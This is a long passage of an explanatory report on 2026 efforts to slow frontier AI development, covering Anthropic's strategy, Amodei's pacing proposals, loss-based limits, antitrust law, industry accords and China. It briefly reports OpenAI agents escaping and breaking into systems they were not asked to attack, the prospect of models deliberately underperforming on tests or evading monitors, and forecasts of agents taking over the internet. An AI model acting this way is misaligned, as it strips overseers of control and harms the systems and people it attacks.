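Stopping would now be harder for Anthropic, which sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, because many of its new shareholders will have bought them expecting the company to grow. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh its stated mission against profit. At the stock exchange, Amodei said the company would not bend to business or political pressure on safety, according to *The making of Anthropic*.

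OpenAI's experience suggests how such protections can weaken. In 2023 it named three ways of keeping its incentives in line with a good outcome: its promise to assist a rival, a cap on investors' returns, and control by a nonprofit. It has since abandoned the cap. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company.

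### How a race to the top would work

Anthropic hopes to make other companies' AI safer as well as its own. In his November essay, Amodei describes three ways to do this. Competitors can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Detailed risk reports can help the public oversee the industry. Good practices can attract talented people, which puts pressure on other employers to match those practices.

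The clearest example of that pressure comes from recruits who tell other companies why they turned down their offers. A company that loses a researcher normally has to guess the reason. If several recruits give the same reason, the company learns which practice it lacks and can decide whether adopting it is worth the expense. Amodei writes that this works "almost without fail", and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

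Pressure from recruits should work best when a safety practice costs little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company loses ten researchers a year because it lacks some safety practice, and each is worth $5 million a year to it. It would gain by spending up to $50 million a year on the practice, which is easily enough for a detailed safety report. But a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would lose $500 million if delaying a model cut its sales by 5% for three months. Recruits alone would probably not persuade it to accept the delay.

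Competition for staff and customers should therefore spread cheap, visible practices more easily than expensive ones. A rival might copy what recruits can see, such as a published policy, without spending much on the work behind it. Slowing down is among the most expensive practices. In his September plan, Amodei asks for coordination among companies and help from governments, which suggests he doesn't expect the race to the top to slow the industry by itself.

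### Do safety practices spread?

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that after Anthropic published the first "responsible scaling policy", its safety framework, the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. The dates only partly support this. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI published a comparable one that December, but Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic.

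Anthropic may well have influenced OpenAI, but promises to governments could also explain the later frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Meta promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month.

Embedded evaluators are a clearer test of whether one company's commitment prompts another's. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic committed to them on September 12, 2026, and that Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. The timing makes it very likely that Anthropic's decision prompted OpenAI's. But Altman had only made a promise, and the White House later advocated similar steps, so it will be harder to know why any other company adopts the practice.

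Better evidence would come from a practice that costs money and that no government has requested. Outsiders would need to know when each company adopted it, how strict each version was, and whether the companies kept it once recruits and journalists lost interest. If Anthropic dropped the practice, competitors that dropped it soon afterward had probably been copying Anthropic, while those that kept it may have come to value it for their own reasons.

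Amodei has called the years since he left OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. The comparison doesn't work very well, because OpenAI and Anthropic constantly influence each other. If Anthropic's race to the top succeeds, the two companies should become more alike, so a lasting difference between them would count partly against its theory.

Methods for making AI more capable spread too. Amodei said in the same interview that OpenAI had been first with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and that Anthropic had made related innovations within about six months. If a company leads in both safety and capabilities, its rivals can copy both, and capabilities are usually easier to sell.

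### Would someone else have built it?

In his November essay, Amodei admits "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. The race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether the strategy makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose four labs are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI, and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. A fifth lab joins that is equally capable but has only a 4% chance. The overall risk falls from 10% to 8.8%, because the careful lab has a one in five chance of being first. But if the extra competition makes the other labs hurry and raises their risk to 11.5%, the overall risk returns to 10%. If the other labs instead copy the newcomer's good habits and their risk falls to 9%, the overall risk falls to 8%. A careful lab's effect on its competitors can therefore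 change the overall risk about as much as its own care does.

There is good evidence that Anthropic has made OpenAI, its main competitor, hurry. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, and that its coding tool had become a favorite of software developers. OpenAI was reorganizing its products around its own coding tool and agents, and Altman admitted to "some missteps". Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the boom in generative AI might have come more slowly without the rivalry. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) blamed the split between the two companies for a race-like push toward more powerful models.

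Critics can also point to the earlier work of Anthropic's founders. Anthropic says that members of its founding team worked out in 2019 how AI improves with scale, and then led the effort to train GPT-3 at OpenAI. Amodei has said that many people inside and outside OpenAI did not yet believe in scaling. So some of the people who argued that powerful AI was coming anyway had helped bring it closer. Other researchers would probably have made the same discovery, but perhaps a year or more later, and that delay would have given safety researchers more time.

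The forum post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* answers "at least a little", though "not actually that much". It points out that few of the many AI companies are at the frontier. Losing one of fifty companies that could build the most capable models would hardly matter, but losing one of three could matter a great deal. The argument that someone else would build these models anyway was therefore more convincing when Anthropic was a small company in 2021 than it is now that Anthropic leads the industry.

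Each company may be right that someone else would build the technology if it stopped, but that would not hold if they all stopped together. If OpenAI stopped, Anthropic and Google would continue, and each of them could reason the same way. Amodei said in March 2025 that until recently only three to five companies, all American, could produce frontier models. So for most of Anthropic's history, "someone else" meant a few companies that a single government could have regulated. Amodei's remaining reply is that authoritarian states would build the technology if democracies stopped.

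The best evidence in Anthropic's favor may be the reaction to its call for pacing. The leading labs kept going after the 2023 pause letter, but Berkowitz reported that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei publishing his essay in September 2026. Better evidence of danger, particularly the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer, explains some of the difference. But competitors also had reason to listen to a company that might lose money by slowing down. An organization that had only done research and campaigned could not have offered to slow its own frontier models.

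The endorsements don't yet show that Anthropic has reduced the risk. The evidence that it made its rivals safer is still mostly policies and promises, while the evidence that it sped them up includes revenue and reorganized products. If the labs do slow down, Anthropic's presence at the frontier will have been much more valuable than when it mainly added another fast competitor.

### Elon Musk

Musk is the clearest example of the same tension. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared that Google would control AI. In March 2023 he signed the pause letter, about two weeks after registering xAI in Nevada. The pause would have restricted OpenAI but had very little effect on xAI, a start-up that did not yet have a model.

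That doesn't show he was insincere, because he had warned about AI for years. He may have believed that a pause was best but that, without one, it was better to have his own lab. But acting on this reasoning added another competitor to the race, and anyone rich enough to start a lab could justify it the same way.

Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in September 2026, and Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, and AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* both grouped Musk's reply with Altman's. But Altman promised to match a specific practice, while Musk's reply did not commit SpaceXAI to anything. As in 2023, a slowdown that applied only to the leaders would have helped Musk catch up.

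## What would a coordinated slowdown involve, and who has agreed to one?

A coordinated slowdown would need a limit that applies to every leading lab, a way to measure whether a lab has reached it, inspectors to check, and a penalty for going over. By early December 2026, no two frontier labs had announced such a limit. Anthropic had delayed one of its own models and promised a short waiting period for later ones. Six companies had signed an accord at the White House and about ten had signed a declaration in Paris, but neither document restricts how fast a company may develop AI.

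### From the employee letter to Amodei's plan

In June 2026 OpenAI was still treating recursive self-improvement as a goal, while Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, worried that governments were responding to AI too slowly. He wrote that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at leading AI companies. Slowing AI development would give governments more time to respond, and from July people at both OpenAI and Anthropic talked more about slowing down.

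The employee letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28. A copy of its list from that day has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives a count of 1,224 for the next day, and Willison put it at 1,324 in early August. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark.

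The signers wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that nobody could predict exactly how much this would accelerate progress. They therefore asked the US government to help develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing that progress. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these tools as a way to slow AI down if that ever became necessary.

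OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the staff letter, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. He also said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. The letter is therefore better evidence of what the two companies wanted from Washington than of what their staff would have written alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting slower development. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

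Amodei accepted that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he feared what more capable agents would do if they were just as badly aligned. His prediction that such agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months assumes that alignment does not improve, and a slowdown is supposed to provide time to improve it. He also wrote that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

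Altman replied the same day that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks (quoted in Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the Frontier*). Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay too, and Nadella and Suleyman welcomed parts of it. Zuckerberg and Huang refused to join.

### The three steps and whom they bind

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he thinks countries and companies could take out of order.

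| Step | What it involves | Who had committed to it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get ongoing, employee-like access to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how a lab trains its models | Anthropic, which had begun working with some; OpenAI had promised to do the same |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Nobody |
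| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and deal with the problem of verifying them | Nobody |

Only the first step produced a commitment, and that commitment doesn't slow anything by itself. It is meant to let rivals check that a later promise to slow down is being kept. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, this should make pacing easier to sustain.

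How much outsiders learn depends on what evaluators are allowed to publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had extensive access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could redact non-public information and had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed the evidence because it could have helped other developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted evidence.

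Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing research secrets in the name of safety could speed up the race. A rival also needs only a trustworthy answer to a narrow question, such as whether Anthropic used a new model for research before it was allowed to. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. It is far easier for an evaluator to certify that a company complied with a clear rule than that progress is safe.

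Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about the September commitment. If METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise, it could tell the public or the board, but it could not fine the company or halt a training run.

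### Five principles for a law

Amodei addressed part of that objection on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for American legislation. Eli Lifland quotes most of the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used.

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
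- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would have to test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
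- **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favors blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The power to block internal use makes this much stronger than a rule about products, because it would cover a lab that built a dangerous model and never sold it. It would also give officials a lot of discretion, so Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather the government made them than the companies.

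The waiting period, the most original part of the plan, targets the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20% faster. If they have to keep using the old model for 60 days, they finish work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the lab loses 10 days. If the new model would double their speed, the lab loses 30 days. The rule therefore delays a lab little while AI is a modest help to researchers, and more as AI takes over their work.

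A lab could get around the waiting period by releasing a series of small improvements internally and arguing that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. Regulators would need to compare each model with the one researchers were using when the last waiting period ended, so that small improvements added up.

Lifland estimated how much time such rules would buy, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

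| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer waiting period generously assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model. These estimates are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

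Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how much time would be enough. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than the American lead over China allows without an international deal. If Amodei is right, a few delays of several months each could make a real difference. On Lifland's view, those delays would be practice for a much larger slowdown.

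### What Anthropic did on its own

Amodei announced three voluntary measures alongside the five principles. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it would try waiting 14 days before using the model for capabilities research. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the company's alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

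Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. This may matter as much as the dates, since a delay makes a model safer only if someone uses the time to work on safety.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The two judgments are compatible. The delay may cost Anthropic six weeks of sales from a better model, but its researchers keep improving their methods while they wait and can use the improvements when training begins.

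The delay may matter more as a signal. Competitors can doubt a chief executive's essay, but a company that only wanted to slow its rivals would have less reason to delay its own model first. The signal would be stronger if an outside evaluator confirmed that the model had been ready to train in November, because a lab can present an ordinary technical delay as caution.

### How could anyone measure the pace?

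A limit is useless unless people can tell when a lab has reached it. When Pachocki proposed tying limits to perplexity in November, he published OpenAI's own figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text of *N* tokens is

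loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

where each *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and the last one is the *N*th. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. At one half, its loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so these two models have perplexities of 4 and 2. The second is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely answers.

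Under Pachocki's plan, labs would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, so the length of a delay would depend on progress in safety instead of a date. This is OpenAI's most concrete proposal for pacing.

OpenAI's figures also support Amodei's claim that progress has accelerated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, each tested on the same private sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Thirteen models are a small sample, and code may not be typical of everything a model learns. But the change is too large to dismiss, and Google's report of steady progress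 in October shows only that its own labs had not seen the same acceleration.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a basis for a limit. The main problem is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number.

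| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, but it is much less capable. The difference in loss between them equals more than a year of progress at the pre-2026 rate. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

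*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes two of Anthropic's worries about how labs might respond to a loss limit. Labs might rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or spend the time finding better ways to train. Either would leave them ready to leap forward when the limit rose.

Labs could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, because it is harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe.

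According to Faisal, Kaplan would use three other measures together: a capability score taken after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the labs would verify them. These measures cover more of the danger than loss does, but a model that can tell it is being tested might deliberately do badly. Loss mostly avoids this problem because a raw pretrained model has no obvious way to hide how well it predicts text. Regulators would do better to use loss as one warning sign than to discard it.

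Computing power is the other candidate, since officials can count chips and measure electricity more easily than they can judge intelligence. But the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its capability. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Better methods had improved them more than extra computing had.

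The AI Futures Project prefers to cap all the computing power a company spends on capabilities research. That would also limit the search for better methods, at least where the search needs large experiments. Such a cap requires a definition of capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would exclude some safety work and product development. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities research, because a loophole would do more harm than an unfair classification. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. It would be easy to enforce but would leave no computing power for making models safer.

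In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that each company publish how it divides its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic released a first set of its own figures. If its rivals published theirs in the same form, a later agreement could start from those figures.

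### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

The employee letter's signers acknowledged that no single lab could afford to ease off alone, according to Axios, and the two-firm example shows why.

Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a lab can sometimes slow down alone. It can do this if it is ahead or willing to accept the losses, but those losses grow quickly with the length of the delay. A lab that is three months ahead would still lead after a six-week delay but would be behind after a six-month one. The companies' argument that they cannot slow down alone is therefore a good reason to refuse long delays, but not short ones.

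American competition law is an obstacle to the leading labs agreeing on a long delay together. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts almost always treat a deal between competitors to limit what they produce as illegal. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed not to train more capable models for six months, their customers could argue that the three had conspired to withhold a better product. Companies and executives can face criminal charges, and people who win private suits can collect three times their losses.

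A good motive is a weak defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competition would produce cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court answered that making exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law, and that such arguments should be made to Congress.

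Antitrust law complicates a coordinated slowdown. In a stag hunt, the most useful thing a company can tell a rival is "we will stop if you do," but a prosecutor could present that as an offer to conspire. Pachocki's plan has each lab adopt the limits individually, which is safer because companies may lawfully act alike if they have not agreed to. But a series of public promises, each conditional on the others, might still look enough like an agreement to be challenged in court. Plaintiffs are already suing four of Meta's rivals on antitrust grounds.

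Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could provide it by imposing the same limit on every company, which would make an agreement between them unnecessary, or by exempting safety agreements from the Sherman Act. The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense, and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust claims. The government used that power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether it would cover an agreement to develop something more slowly.

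Competition law explains why the labs have not made a private deal. But courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, so competition law would not excuse a lab that said it wanted a common limit and then opposed legislation to create one.

The ban also protects the public, because if a few companies could suspend competition whenever they cited safety, they could delay better products and keep prices high. An exemption would be easier to justify if it expired on a set date, required officials to approve each agreement, and covered only training and safety, not prices or customers.

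### What the companies have signed

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted six companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* placed Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which it called xAI, at the meeting. The companies promised four layers of oversight for frontier AI:

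- internal controls
- internal audits
- audits by outsiders
- supervision by the company's board

The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A company that ignored it would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

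Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected an industry-wide slowdown two weeks earlier, so their companies' participation suggests that the accord has little to do with pace. It could still help a slowdown indirectly, because outside auditors who examine a lab's controls in 2026 could later check its compliance with a speed limit. Amodei wrote that the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

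The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of frontier models commit to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Companies and governments commit to share information about serious incidents.

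The promise about shutdowns is the most relevant to pacing, since a lab that can't stop a model safely can't keep a promise to pause. It also covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. But the signers decide for themselves when outside evaluation is appropriate, and the text sets no deadline, no common level of acceptable risk and no penalty. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked effective means of enforcement.

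Official lists of the signers differ. The Dutch government names nine governments and nine companies. Canada's list, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), has six governments and ten companies, the tenth being the Japanese developer Sakana AI. According to the Canadian announcement, the declaration was still open to new signers, so the lists may date from different times. Both lists have the same entries for the companies below.

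| Company | Endorsed the employee letter by July 29 | White House accord, September 29 | Paris Call, November 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No, though employees signed | Yes | No |
| Meta | No, though employees signed, including the chief scientist of its superintelligence lab | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No | No | Yes |
| IBM | No | No | No |
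| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| SpaceXAI | No | Yes | No |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every column. IBM's absence is unsurprising, because it trains no frontier models. Google's absence from Paris is more surprising, because Hassabis had said two months earlier that the direction of Amodei's plan was correct. Whether a company signed is weak evidence of whether it supports a slowdown, because none of the three documents requires a slowdown and a company may have legal or diplomatic reasons not to sign a particular document.

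### Is pacing a form of regulatory capture?

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. Responding on X to an essay by Jack Clark about the dangers of AI, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that month that California's new AI safety law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted small companies from its main requirements, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

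The easiest way to test the charge is to ask who would pay for each rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk assessments and audits in Amodei's plan cost a company $20 million a year. Anthropic, with annualized revenue above $65 billion, would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. A law that covered both would protect Anthropic from competition, whatever Amodei intended, but one that covered only frontier developers would cost the start-up nothing.

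The waiting period would tend to work against the leaders. It applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a company catching up might be free to use its best model immediately while Anthropic waited. Limits on capability are more worrying because a lab that reached the limit first could keep selling the best model allowed, and a challenger could match it but never overtake it. The longer such a limit lasted, the more it would favor companies that were already large.

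Amodei also opposes some provisions that a company seeking regulatory capture would want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that complying with a new AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas. Large companies usually prefer a single national rule and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. Anthropic's call for a crackdown on distillation fits the accusation better, because a crackdown would hold back competitors.

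Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, makes a different objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse and is glad Amodei admits it. But he thinks Amodei's moral concerns can't be reconciled with his financial interests, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf concludes that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

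That is an argument for public control of pacing, and Amodei moves toward such control in his November essay, where he asks for licensed testers and a government that can block training. Karpf's doubts still apply to the details, because Anthropic knows more about its models than any legislator does and will have a lot of influence over which capabilities a law limits and when. Congress could reduce that influence by giving an agency its own technical staff and consulting researchers and smaller companies that have no stake in Anthropic's lead.

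## Does rivalry with China justify moving fast?

Many people who want American companies to keep moving fast argue that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous and that slowing down would give China that lead. Both premises are partly right, but the conclusion also depends on an often unstated premise, that falling behind China would be worse than the accidents and conflicts a race could cause. The United States can also protect its lead by guarding its chips and models, without training new models as fast as possible.

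### What companies have used the argument to ask for

In February 2025 the White House asked for public comments on a planned AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that handled the comments, said the plan was to "sustain and enhance America’s AI dominance". That goal gave any company that responded a reason to mention China, so the submissions show what each company wanted more reliably than how much it feared China.

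OpenAI (2025) wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI warned that the 781 AI bills introduced in American states that year could burden American companies, and that such laws would be harder to enforce against Chinese ones. It proposed shielding companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they joined a voluntary federal partnership. It also argued that Chinese developers would ignore copyright, so American ones needed the freedom to train on copyrighted work.

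OpenAI has a point about enforcement, because a state has little power over a Chinese company whose model anyone can download. But how much a rule slows American labs depends on whether it delays development or only release. If a law required two weeks of testing before each release, American products would reach the public two weeks later. The delays would not add up from one model to the next, because labs could keep developing during the testing.

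Anthropic (2025) used the same rivalry to argue for restrictions. It wanted the government to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, and to make smuggling through other countries harder. It also asked for government tests of powerful models, and thought testing should become compulsory if there was evidence of critical national security risks. One reason it gave was that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when they were clearly malicious. But Anthropic also used competition with China to argue for rapid growth, asking for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and much wider use of AI in government.

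*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared the companies' requests. The companies all wanted to change President Biden's "diffusion rule", which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, but they disagreed about how.

| Company | Main requests in early 2025 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws; freedom to train on copyrighted work; more countries able to buy chips without a cap | Lower legal costs and more foreign customers |
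| Google | One national framework instead of state laws; no liability for developers when others misuse their tools; relief from the diffusion rule | Lower legal costs and more cloud sales abroad |
| Microsoft | More countries able to buy chips without a cap; better enforcement against unapproved data centers | More cloud sales abroad and fewer small competitors |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls; government testing; better security at labs | Weaker Chinese competitors |

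Microsoft called the diffusion rule "a gift to China’s rapidly expanding AI sector", as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft warns Trump against ‘strategic misstep’ in AI race* (2025). It feared that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to China. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) argued that export controls were essential because they preserved America's lead in computing power. Both companies described real dangers, since strict limits can push neutral countries toward Chinese suppliers and loose ones can let chips reach China.

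On May 8, 2025, Sam Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Altman said America was not ahead by a huge amount of time. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about requiring government approval before release, Altman said that would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had suggested that Congress consider licensing the most capable models. By 2025, China was a stronger competitor, but OpenAI also had far more to lose from a licensing requirement.

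Smith told the senators that the race would be won by the country whose technology was most widely adopted in the rest of the world. That January, he had written that America had to "move quickly and effectively" to promote its AI abroad, TelecomTalk reported. This is an argument for selling existing products faster. Microsoft could still do that under a limit on training new frontier models, unless Chinese models became good enough to win its customers.

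### Would a Chinese lead be dangerous?

The worst fear is that an authoritarian government would use very powerful AI to dominate other countries permanently. Even a smaller Chinese lead could matter, because a government with better hacking tools could steal secrets or shut down power grids. OpenAI also warned that Beijing could compel a company such as DeepSeek to alter its models to cause harm.

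A country would probably need a large lead in AI to dominate others permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but one at level 29 could probably still defend itself. Military strength also depends on how many weapons a country can build, and factories don't grow as fast as software improves.

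The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a similar point using the example of the atomic bomb. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb in 1945 but lost it four years later. If American labs build superintelligence, the institute expects Chinese labs to follow closely.

Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to doubt this comparison, because it might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. But a country gains no advantage over its rival if it loses control of its AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such rapid progress would make AI harder for any government to control.

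An American monopoly on superintelligence would also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence could help a dictator hold power indefinitely, but point out that this could happen in the United States too. Americans would therefore need limits on their own government's power even if their country won, although this doesn't make the American and Chinese governments equivalent.

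### How long could the United States slow down?

Two estimates from late 2026 give a rough idea of the American lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

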